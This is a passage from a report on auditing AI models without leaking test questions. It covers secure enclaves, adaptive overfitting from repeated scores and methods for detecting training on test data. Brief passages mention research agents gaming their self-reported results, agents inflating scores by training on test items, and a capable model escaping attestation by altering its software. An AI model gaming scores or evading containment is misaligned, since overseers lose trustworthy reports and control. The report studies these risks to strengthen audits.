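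Attestation would not have exposed NEAR AI's flaw, because the flawed program was the one the company meant to run. Finding such flaws takes skilled reviewers, and few have looked. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services. Chips can also have weaknesses. *Attestable Audits* (2025) mentions several kinds of attack on enclaves, including side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing. An evaluation enclave that runs for an hour and serves two known parties gives attackers far fewer chances than a public service does, but the evaluator should still refuse any attestation that shows a developer mode or a software version with a known flaw.

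Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also help contain a very capable model, because the hash would stop matching if the model changed the software around it. But the measurements they describe record each layer as it loads, and the attack on NEAR AI shows that someone can run new code after that point. An auditor testing a model that is good at finding software flaws would need another safeguard, such as a program outside the model's reach that keeps checking the enclave.

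Even if nobody breaks in, the evaluator can't see the weights, so it can't tell whether the model in the enclave is the one that customers use. A developer could upload a more cautious version, or leave out the filters used in the finished product. The enclave could publish a hash of the weights, which the developer would then have to match in its public service. Some of the technology for this exists. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions. A cruder check is to ask the enclave model and the public one the same harmless questions and look for differences.

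### Which tests fit inside

The method suits tests in which a model that fits on one machine gives written replies to a fixed list of questions. Many knowledge tests and refusal audits are like this, as are tests of medical AI, where the secret data are patients' records. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that hospitals can now use enclaves to test a company's model on their data without exposing the data or the model's code.

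AVERI's staff marked the replies themselves, which is slow for a large test. A model grader would be faster, but sending the replies to another company's API would let that company see them, and the questions can often be worked out from them. To prevent that, the grader would have to run inside the enclave or on the evaluator's own machines.

The enclave could in principle handle coding tests by holding both the hidden tests and a sealed area for running the model's code. That code would then run in the same enclave as the tests, so the evaluator would need a strong barrier between them or a second enclave for the marking.

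Tests that need the open web don't work in the enclave. It protects the questions by blocking outgoing messages, and a model's web searches may contain the question. An evaluator can load a saved collection of web pages into the enclave, but that only tests how well the model searches those pages.

The largest models don't fit yet either. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 chips like the one in the pilot just to hold the weights. Trask and colleagues say that leading models are growing beyond that size, and they plan to link many protected machines together. The report on the 2024 trial warned that larger clusters create new side channels, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a model is built. Until someone solves this, developers can use enclaves for their small models but not for the largest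 ones, which most need an audit.

Some audits also need to look inside the model, for example to find abilities that its replies conceal. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that would let evaluators measure a model's internal activity without revealing the weights. The enclave would also limit how much information could leave it.

For the tests that do fit, the main constraint is now people's time. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed their work more than computing did. Standard contracts and software that reviewers have already approved would help most. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, is working on the wider problem with OpenMined under a research agreement announced in March (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

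Another approach runs the model directly on encrypted questions, without an enclave. The developer's machines never decrypt the questions, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust a chip maker to keep them secret, but the method is slow. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) announces a system from the company Belfort that runs Llama 3.1 8B this way at two tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that speed, a thousand replies of 300 tokens each would take about 42 hours. An auditor could accept that, but Llama 3.1 8B is a small model with public weights, so the auditor could download it instead.

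An auditor that must use an API should get a no-logging contract and keep the answer key on its own server. It should also assume that the developer has every question sent, and note this in the test's provenance record.

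## Limiting what reported scores reveal

A secure enclave can hide every question and reply from the developer, but the developer usually still learns the score. One score reveals very little about the answer key. But a developer that gets hundreds of scores and keeps the model versions that score well can end up with a model that fits the key, even though nobody has read a question.

### How scores leak answers

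Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer can submit answers as often as it likes but sees only the total score. It submits 200 sets of random guesses. About half of them score 50% or better by luck, so these sets match the answer key slightly more than half the time on average. The developer then answers each question by majority vote among the lucky sets. The combined answers should score about 60%, although the developer knows nothing about the subject and would still get about 50% on new questions.

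In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) tried this on a simulated answer key with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The combined answers seemed to beat chance on those 4,000 but were about 50% correct on the other 8,000.

Developers try a change to a model, look at its test score and keep the change if the score rises. Some of these changes improve the model, and others just happen to suit the test questions. *Adaptive overfitting* is the gap that this process creates between a model's score and its true ability. It can happen without bad intent, and even if the developer never trains on a test item.

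### Choosing models before and after seeing scores

If a developer fixes all its models before it sees any scores, testing more of them does little harm. For $k$ models and $n$ test items, Blum and Hardt give the standard bound:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the margin that covers every score with 95% confidence:

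$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

On a 1,000-item test, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 5.9 for 27 models and 7.3 for 1,000 models. It grows slowly because $k$, the number of models, is inside a logarithm.

The bound no longer holds when the developer uses earlier scores to choose its next model. Blum and Hardt show that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can then grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, so four times as many submissions can roughly double it. With 1,000 sets of random guesses, the majority-vote trick would score about 71% on the 1,000-item test, which is 21 points too high, compared with a margin of 7.3 points for 1,000 models fixed in advance.

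The size of the problem depends on how much the developer learns from each reply. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if everything the developer has learned fits into $b$ bits, it could have learned at most $2^b$ different things. Each leads to one next model, so an auditor can list all the possible models and apply the first bound to the whole list.

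In ten rounds of testing on 1,000 items, an exact score has 1,001 possible values each round, so the list of possible models is enormous and the guaranteed margin of error is about 18 points. If the custodian reports only "pass" or "fail", there are 1,023 possible models (1 + 2 + 4 and so on up to 512), and the margin is 7.3 points. If testing also stops at the first pass, every earlier reply must have been "fail", so there are only ten possible models and the margin is 5.5 points. Revealing less therefore narrows the guaranteed margin considerably, although actual errors will usually be much smaller than any of these margins.

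### Replying with less than a score

Dwork and colleagues designed a *reusable holdout* that a developer can safely consult many times. When the developer submits a model, an algorithm called Thresholdout compares the model's average result on the held-out set with its average on practice data from the same population. If the two are close, the algorithm reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, the model has overfitted to the practice data, and the algorithm returns the held-out result with random noise added. This use of noise comes from *differential privacy*, a method of releasing statistics that hardly depend on any single record.

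Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) presents an algorithm as a way to avoid collecting costly new data for each analysis. The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of times it detects overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size.

The algorithm is harder to use in an audit of a language model. The custodian would need a public practice set that closely matches the secret one, which the MLCommons safety benchmark roughly has. But developers train on public practice prompts, so most models would score higher on those than on the secret ones. The algorithm would then give a noisy score nearly every time and soon use up its allowance.

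Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* needs no practice data. The leaderboard shows a new score only if the submission beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the best score so far is 62%. If the next submission scores 63%, the leaderboard still shows 62%. If it scores 64.9%, the leaderboard shows 64%. The developer can't tell whether a small change helped slightly, did nothing or made the model worse, so it can't raise its score by keeping one small lucky change after another.

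In the worst case, the Ladder's error grows roughly in proportion to $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, which is far better than $\sqrt{k/n}$ when there are many submissions. It also performed well in the simulation with random guesses. Blum and Hardt then reran a real photo-quality competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

A developer can weaken the Ladder by using several accounts, each of which gets its own set of replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to maintain a given accuracy. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes an improved algorithm and a new attack that affects it differently from earlier algorithms.

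A simpler version reveals even less. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, replaced the score with a single bit showing whether a submission beat the previous best. With 5,000 items, up to 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed margin is about 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement.

One experiment tested this with AI agents that design and train other models, using eight datasets that ranged from census records to images and text. On all eight, agents that got one bit of feedback per submission did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. The useful changes were apparently large enough to detect without exact scores. Developers may therefore lose little when a custodian withholds the exact score, although a company tuning a leading model may need to detect smaller improvements than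 these agents did.

### Reporting the best of 27

Even a developer that learns nothing from its scores can benefit from choosing which one to publish. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 1,000 items has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants whose errors are independent. The highest of 27 random draws is on average about two standard errors above the mean, so the best variant should score about 3 points too high.

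| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, 1,000 items | Expected excess, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 27 | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |

Variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the excess is half what it would be if the errors were independent. When the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead reflects that difference.

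A small overestimate of a system's performance can matter a great deal in a safety audit. If a test requires a system to refuse at least 99% of 500 harmful prompts, a system with a true refusal rate of 98% has about a 6.5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests 27 variants with that same true rate and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 84%. Replying only "pass" or "fail" doesn't prevent this, because the developer needs only one pass.

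The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. They combined records of 2 million contests between models, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025, and sampled live contests to look for unreleased models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had tested 10. The Arena didn't require companies to publish all these results.

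In a small experiment, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that could publish either score would naturally choose the higher one.

The paper's estimate of the total benefit is less convincing. It comes from a simulation, and the paper reports the result inconsistently, giving the increase in the best score as about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The paper acknowledges that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

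The Arena's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They say that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary and that the real benefit is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of contests, while a 100-point lead means winning 64%. The operators add that any provider may test several variants, that their policy has been public since March 2024, and that a good leaderboard should help companies find their best model.

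They also point out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. That is true, but a company that picks the best of many scores benefits from this chance variation. If each score has a 95% margin of about 20 points either way, as these roughly did, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. The benefit would be smaller with more votes per variant, which is compatible with the operators' lower figure. The software developer Simon Willison made a similar complaint about the Arena's first reply on social media, which said that the Arena publishes only the score of the model a company releases. He objected that this left out how the company chose that model.

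The operators' best argument is that new votes keep arriving after a company has chosen which variant to release, and these gradually remove the bias. They promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, they would mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. A fixed test gets no new votes, so an inflated score stays inflated unless the custodian retests the chosen variant on items that weren't used to choose it.

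### Why heavily reused tests held up

Years of reusing popular tests have done much less damage than the theory allows. Researchers checked this by building new versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with the original methods. Van Gemert reports that accuracy fell by 11–14% on the new ImageNet and 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10. Researchers attribute most of the drop to differences between the old and new images, since models ranked in roughly the same order on both versions.

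In his own experiment on 36,000 models, choosing settings by test scores instead of by separate data raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, where both methods picked the same settings almost half the time. On a small language test, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points. Each run tried only 30 settings at random, so a developer who used each score to choose the next settings could gain more.

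The largest body of evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle gives competitors all the test items without labels, but during the competition it reports public scores on only some of them. The other items determine the final ranking, so comparing the public and final scores shows how much competitors overfitted. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little overfitting, typically under 1 point of accuracy even among the best submissions. In the busiest competition they examined in detail, the public and final scores matched closely despite 35,247 submissions.

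One reason is that most people aren't attacking the test. Blum and Hardt suggest that someone who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the last one is in effect following the Ladder's rule. Successful methods may also be too simple to contain much information about the answer key. Bertran and colleagues had one AI agent summarise another's best method in at most 32 tokens. Using only that summary and the training data, a third agent matched the original result or came within 5% of it in 38 of 41 cases.

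These results are less reassuring for audits than for competitions. The busiest Kaggle competition based its public scores on about 249,000 items, whereas a safety audit may have a few hundred. One competition with a large gap had only 90 public test items, and another had data from only seven people. Kaggle also limited how often competitors could submit, so its record partly shows that restrictions work.

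AI agents can also search for much longer than people do. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that research agents overfit when they use the same data to guide a long search and to pick the final model. Bertran and colleagues saw no overfitting over up to several hundred rounds when agents received only scores. The two findings may be compatible, because the agents in *AIRA_2* reported their own results and sometimes gamed them, and programming errors inflated some scores.

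Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the reusable holdout and the Ladder, still calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He credits their success to stable rankings, but says this stability doesn't extend to the many-task rankings now common for language models. Adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top. According to Quanta Magazine's October 2026 summary of his view, benchmarks are broken but fixable.

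### What a custodian can restrict

A custodian can limit feedback only if it scores the submissions itself. A developer that has both the questions and the answer key can run the test privately as often as it likes, as OpenAI could with most of FrontierMath.

The simplest restriction is a cap on submissions. It should apply to the whole company, including its affiliates, since a cap on each account is easy to avoid. Singh and colleagues suggest that a company should test at most three variants at a time. This limit would still allow three new variants every week for a year, so a custodian should also cap the total for each release.

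Rounding scores offers limited protection. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which hid almost nothing. Blum and Hardt prove that the majority-vote trick still works when scores are rounded to the nearest $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 3 percentage points on a 1,000-item test. The Ladder's margin gives more protection because it withholds most new scores.

Withholding the deciding score until the end is more effective. The custodian can split the test at random, as Kaggle does, give feedback on one part and use the other only for the final decision. The developer then can't adapt to the items that decide the audit, although one of its models could still score well by luck if it enters many. The final score is also less precise because it uses fewer items. If the final part has 500 of the 1,000 items, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.2 points. A single-use exam applies the same idea more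 strictly.

The custodian should also avoid saying which items the model got wrong. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents full access to the test items and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data, often because the agents had trained on the items. The experiment also changed other things, including the instructions and, for some tasks, the size of the test, so it doesn't isolate the effect of seeing items. But it does show that agents told to maximise a score can use the items to inflate it.

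Developers have a good reason to want this information, since it's hard to fix a safety problem without seeing an example. The custodian can provide examples of similar failures from a separate practice set. It should also be careful with category scores, because splitting 1,000 items into 20 categories gives the developer 20 numbers instead of one, each with a standard error of about 7 points.

Finally, the custodian can require disclosure of every run. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish all results permanently, including those of private variants. Companies may object to revealing unreleased models, but the custodian could publish the scores under code names. Readers can allow for luck if they know that a score was the best of 27.

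When an audit decides whether a company may release a model, the developer should name the exact version to be audited before seeing any score from the final items. If that version fails and the developer tests a replacement, the custodian should use new items for the second test, and the report should include both results.

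## Checking whether a model was trained on the test

Limits on scores don't help if the test questions, and perhaps the answers, were in the model's training data. The most direct check is to search that data, but usually only the developer can do that. Other checks look for traces of the test in the finished model. They can work well when a model has memorised a test word for word, but are much weaker when it learned from reworded copies.

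### How test items reach the training data

Most of the known ways that test items get into training data are accidental. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, lists three: web pages that quote test items, synthetic data built from test problems, and public datasets that include the test portion of a benchmark. Synthetic data is training text written by a language model, often by rewording existing questions, so it can contain a test item in different words.

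Coding tests also leak through code repositories. The open-source projects behind SWE-bench Verified, for example, publish their fixes, which are the answers to the test. A developer that trains a model on those projects exposes it to the answers, even without downloading the test.

Tests could also leak into training data through logs of real use. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released the model Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI in July 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens recording how people and AI agents work on code. If an auditor ran a private coding test through such a product, the test could end up in the next model's training data, though there is no evidence that this happened with Grok 4.5.

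Grok 4.5's maker, Cursor, says in a footnote that an earlier snapshot of its codebase was accidentally included in the training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, the company's own coding test. Cursor called the exact effect "unclear". It left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, although one of its product pages listed CursorBench among the model's results. Cursor also removed the data for future models and began a larger update of the test. It reports that a later model, Grok 4.7, scored 48.6% on the updated version.

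Outsiders would have struggled to find this leak, because both the code and the test belonged to Cursor. Even a search of the training data for the test questions might have missed it, because a codebase can contain the solutions without the questions.

Some of the main checks (canary strings, watermarks and score caps) work only if the author builds them into the test before releasing it.

| Check | What it needs | Who can usually run it | Needs preparation before release? |
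|---|---|---|---|
| Text-overlap search | The training data and the test items | The developer | No |
| Canary string | A unique marker in every copy of the test | The developer, to filter data; anyone, to question the model | Yes |
| Watermark | Specially reworded items, a secret key and the model's word probabilities | The test's author | Yes |
| Item-order test | The original file and the model's word probabilities | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | No |
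| Recall questions | The original items | Anyone who has them | No |
| Twin test | New items that match the old ones | Anyone who can write them | No |
| Cap on accuracy | Randomised answers | Anyone who can see the score | Yes |

### Searching the training data

Developers usually search for *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* words or word fragments. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a large collection of translated training text, gives a typical procedure. A program standardises the formatting of each test item and indexes every run of 8 to 13 words. It then treats each training document the same way and removes any content that matches the index.

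*K2-Horizon* searched its data for 208 tests, using runs of eight. Even in the worst-affected part of the data, only 0.026% of documents contained a match.

A small share of the training data can match many test questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on models from NVIDIA, describes a search for test questions in the data used in the later stages of training. NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 1,808 test questions, or 6% of the questions in the 30 tests it checked.

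The bigger weakness is that these searches can miss reworded test items. *K2-Horizon* states that its search won't find a paraphrased or translated item. *Soft Contamination* (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", texts with the same meaning in different words, in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. It found them for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs. In controlled experiments, training on such duplicates raised test scores by up to 22 points. Yet all the filtering methods that the paper found major labs naming compare wording, not meaning.

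Some of these duplicates are probably coincidental, since MBPP's exercises are simple and many people have written similar ones without seeing the test. But a coincidental duplicate can raise a score as much as a copied question can.

NVIDIA's search went further than most by also comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and using a language model to check each close match. This finds many paraphrases, though *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* warns that texts with different meanings can have similar embeddings if their styles are similar.

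Translated training data takes more work to check. The *MultiSynt/MT* collection covers 36 languages, but its makers filtered only the English source documents for one experiment and did not apply that filter to the collection they released. Anyone who trains on it would need to look for test items in all 36 languages.

A search also needs the training data and the test in the same place, and outsiders rarely have the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that developers had published information on how much of their tests appeared in the training data for only 9 of 30 models. If the test is secret, the developer doesn't have the questions. The custodian could give the developer only hashes of the test's eight-word runs. The developer could then find matching documents without reading the rest of the test,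 but would still miss paraphrases.

### A science test with the wrong label

In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, an open language model, and published much of its training data. People who examined the data soon found reworded questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, including those in its best-known subset, GPQA Diamond. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the leak and explained how it happened.

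The team had wanted practice questions, so it planned to reword the training portions of 25 public tests in English and German and add them to the data. Its software identified the training portions by their labels. GPQA has no training portion, but on Hugging Face the whole test carries the default label "train", so the software took all of it. An audit then found similar mistakes with three other tests, none of which the team had used to evaluate Soofi S.

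The team had tracked the model's scores during training and noticed nothing odd. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the leaked questions came in. Over the same period, the score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose by 18.3 points. Droste and colleagues conclude that a small amount of reworded test material in a huge dataset inflates scores slowly, which looks just like real progress.

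Comparing Soofi S with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, was more suggestive. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that Soofi S originally led by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. Once the team had excluded GPQA, its average lead across the English tests was only 0.6 points. The GPQA lead doesn't prove a leak, because Soofi S also led by 7.5 points in English mathematics, but an unusually large lead on one test is a good reason to search the training data for that test.

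The consortium withdrew its GPQA results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison and removed the leaked questions from its dataset. It now checks every source against a list of approved training portions and searches the final data for sequences of words from its tests. Checking the list would have prevented this accident, but the search might have missed the leaked questions because they were paraphrases and some were in German.

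The Decoder adds that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, confirmed the model's results on test data it had withheld. This is useful evidence, although Ellamind's staff had helped build the model.

### Marking the test before release

A *canary string* is a unique marker that a test's author puts in every file. A developer can filter out any document that contains it, and an auditor can later check whether a model reproduces it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, explains how to decide what counts as reproducing it. Its marker is 28 characters long. A program first looks for the exact marker in the model's output, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. It then compares the marker with every 28-character stretch of the output and calculates

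$$1 - \frac{\text{single-character changes needed to turn one into the other}}{28}$$

A copy with two wrong characters would score about 0.93. This second step catches models that remember the marker imperfectly.

The same marker appears in the test's public files and on every private item. If a model reproduces the marker although its developer never had the public files, the private items have probably leaked. But it is hard to show that a developer who trains on web data never had those files. Using separate markers for the public and private items would avoid this. Giving each person who receives the private items a different marker could also show whose copy leaked, much as Dragos's planted secrets did.

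Canary strings depend on developers' cooperation. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, points out that they don't stop a developer who wants to train on the test. They also get lost when someone quotes a question in a forum or rewords it for a synthetic dataset. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have seen the questions.

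A *watermark* is harder to lose because it is in the wording. The test's author has a language model reword each question with a slight preference for certain words, chosen with a secret key. A model that trains on enough of these questions picks up a slight preference for the same words, which the author can measure using the key. The author can calculate how often a model that hadn't trained on the questions would show that preference by chance.

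Further rewording weakens a watermark, and translation may remove it. The author also needs the model's word probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Since the first rewording may change a question's meaning, experts have to check the answers again before release.

### Questioning the finished model

An auditor can also test whether a model has memorized the order of the questions. A test file lists them in some order, often an arbitrary one, and a model that was not trained on the file should assign that order no higher probability than any other. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) cites work by Yonatan Oren and colleagues on this approach.

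The auditor calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for 99 random orders. If the published order is the most probable of the 100, that is fairly strong evidence of a leak, because a model that had never seen the file would give that result only 1 time in 100. This check works only if the model saw many of the questions together and in order, so it misses questions that entered the training data one at a time or in a shuffled file. If the published order follows a pattern, such as easy questions first, the auditor must shuffle only interchangeable questions.

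A simpler approach is to prompt the model to recall details of the test. In February 2026 OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, GPT-5 received the ID, the description, the official fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to get details from the model being tested, changing its approach as it went.

After each turn, another model judged how much specific information the reply contained that the questioner hadn't supplied. When a reply looked like strong evidence, a further judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

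All three models reproduced official fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a problem in Django, a web framework, after seeing a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and fix, including the exact line numbers, from only the problem's identification number. A capable programmer might guess a short fix, but not line numbers or the wording of a comment.

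Information from training can help a model pass the test's flawed problems. The tests for one problem required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced the setting, so the model added it.

OpenAI published examples but didn't say how many of the 500 problems each model could reproduce. The probe shows that all three models had seen some of the test, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI also found leaks in SWE-bench Pro, the test it recommended instead, but these were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI advises test authors to put passwords on test files and developers to filter strictly for canary strings.

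Recall questions are harder to interpret when a model doesn't respond in the expected form. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) rates models for signs of contamination using only their replies. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.57, DeepSeek V3 scored 0.39 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.20. The method requires a model to continue a piece of text, but two Claude models often stopped and replied as an assistant. Such replies were involved in at least 90% of the differences the method detected for those models, so the paper doesn't treat the results as evidence of contamination.

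The developer may keep the questions, so an auditor should ask only about items the developer could already have seen, and should run the questioning model on the auditor's own machines.

### How much exposure raises a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's score depends on how many times the test appears in its training data. They trained small models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million weights, on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems.

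With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. But they hadn't learned any mathematics, and their accuracy fell to 0.04% or less when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

The models' word probabilities changed much sooner than their scores. After training on a single copy, almost all the models gave the correct solutions a higher probability than unlimited training on clean data would have produced, according to the researchers' extrapolation. An auditor who can see probabilities might therefore detect a leak that hasn't yet affected the score.

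Later training can hide or weaken the effect. Training on more fresh text diluted the leaked material. Further training on MATH's separate practice problems made models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test better at predicting its solutions, but made those trained on more than ten copies worse, apparently because they had forgotten some of what they had memorised.

Recitation also became less reliable when models chose their words more randomly. A setting called *temperature* controls this randomness. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little exposure to the test, but cut those of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40. Scores fell most on long solutions, because each extra word is another chance to stray from the memorised text. If the developer lets auditors change the temperature, they could repeat a test at a higher setting and see whether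 the score collapses.

The exact numbers probably don't apply to leading models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so a leading model might need far fewer than 100. Their models also had almost no mathematical ability, which made memorised answers easy to spot. If a model can already solve most of the problems, its score would drop much less on reworded ones.

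### Writing a twin test

A twin test compares a model's scores on the old questions with its scores on newly written ones that match them, as *Benchmark Inflation* did. It needs no access to the training data or the model's probabilities.

Small leaks are hard to find this way. Suppose a model can truly answer 60% of the questions on a test, and it has memorised the answers to a random 10% of them. Its expected score is

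$$0.1 \times 100\% + 0.9 \times 60\% = 64\%$$

On a clean twin test it should score 60%. If each test has 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{500} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{500}} \approx 0.031$$

or 3.1 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. The 4-point gap would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditor would need about 2,300 questions in each test.

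The auditor can reduce the margin of error by closely matching each new question to a particular old one. If a model's results on the two questions in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, the margin for 500 pairs falls to about 4.3 points, which is still slightly more than the gap.

The two sets may also differ in difficulty, as with FrontierMath's withheld problems. The auditor can check this by giving both sets to models whose training ended before the old test appeared.

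Twin tests can miss a model trained on many reworded versions of the questions, because it may improve on both sets. It's debatable whether that counts as a false result. The model has become better at that narrow kind of question, but the auditor may wrongly assume that it has improved across the wider subject.

### Capping the honest score

In *CapBencher*, Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2026) propose a test on which a model that wasn't trained on the answers should not score above a set limit, except by luck. For example, the question "What is 17 × 3?" could become "Work out 17 × 3, then either add 1 or subtract 1, choosing at random." Both 50 and 52 are acceptable answers, but the test writer picks one by coin toss, say 52, and stores only that one. A model that can multiply will match the stored answer half the time.

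If every question works like this, even a perfect model should average 50%. A model that scores much higher has probably seen the stored answers or worked them out from repeated scores. On a 200-question test, the probability that a perfect but honest model scores 60% or more is

$$\sum_{k=120}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.5^{200} \approx 0.0028$$

or about three in a thousand. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the auditor would flag any model that matched at least 113 of the stored answers, or 56.5%.

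Ishida and colleagues trained several open models on leaked answers, and the models' scores rose above the cap. Models trained on the English answers sometimes exceeded it in other languages too. In another experiment, a program repeatedly combined three models, each of which had scored about 40% on a capped version of GSM8K. It received only the total score each time. The combination reached 56.5%, above the cap, so the cap also revealed the overfitting that repeated scoring can cause.

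An auditor can still estimate a model's true accuracy from its capped score, but less precisely. On GSM8K, the standard error rises from about 1.1 points to 2.7, and the test would need about six times as many questions to make up for this.

A cap can also miss partial leaks. A model that can correctly answer 60% of the questions should match the stored answer on about 30%. If it has memorised a random 10% of the stored answers, its expected score is 37%, far below the 50% cap. It would have to memorise about 29% of them before its expected score passed the cap. For such cases, Ishida and colleagues suggest an additional check by a trusted evaluator who uses the true answers.

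Capping an existing test won't reveal past leaks, because a model that memorised the original answers still has to guess which version the author stored. The method also doesn't suit most refusal audits, because a harmful prompt has no set of equally good answers for the author to choose from at random.

### When a check finds nothing

A check may find no leak because there was none, or because the check was too weak to detect one. Shihab and colleagues measured how much the type of leak matters. They trained copies of a small model on different versions of up to 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, with four copies of each. They then compared the model's word probabilities for the leaked questions with those for similar questions it hadn't seen.

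They express the difference in standard deviations, here called $e$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a leak, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs roughly

$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.49}{\alpha e}\right)^2$$

questions, where $\alpha$ is the share that leaked. The last column of the table applies this formula to a 10% leak.

| What the model trained on | Difference, in standard deviations | Questions needed to detect a 10% leak |
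|---|---|---|
| Exact questions and answers | 1.01 | About 600 |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 | About 1,300 |
| The same words in a different order | 0.44 | About 3,200 |
| Answers or explanations only | −0.01 | No detectable difference |

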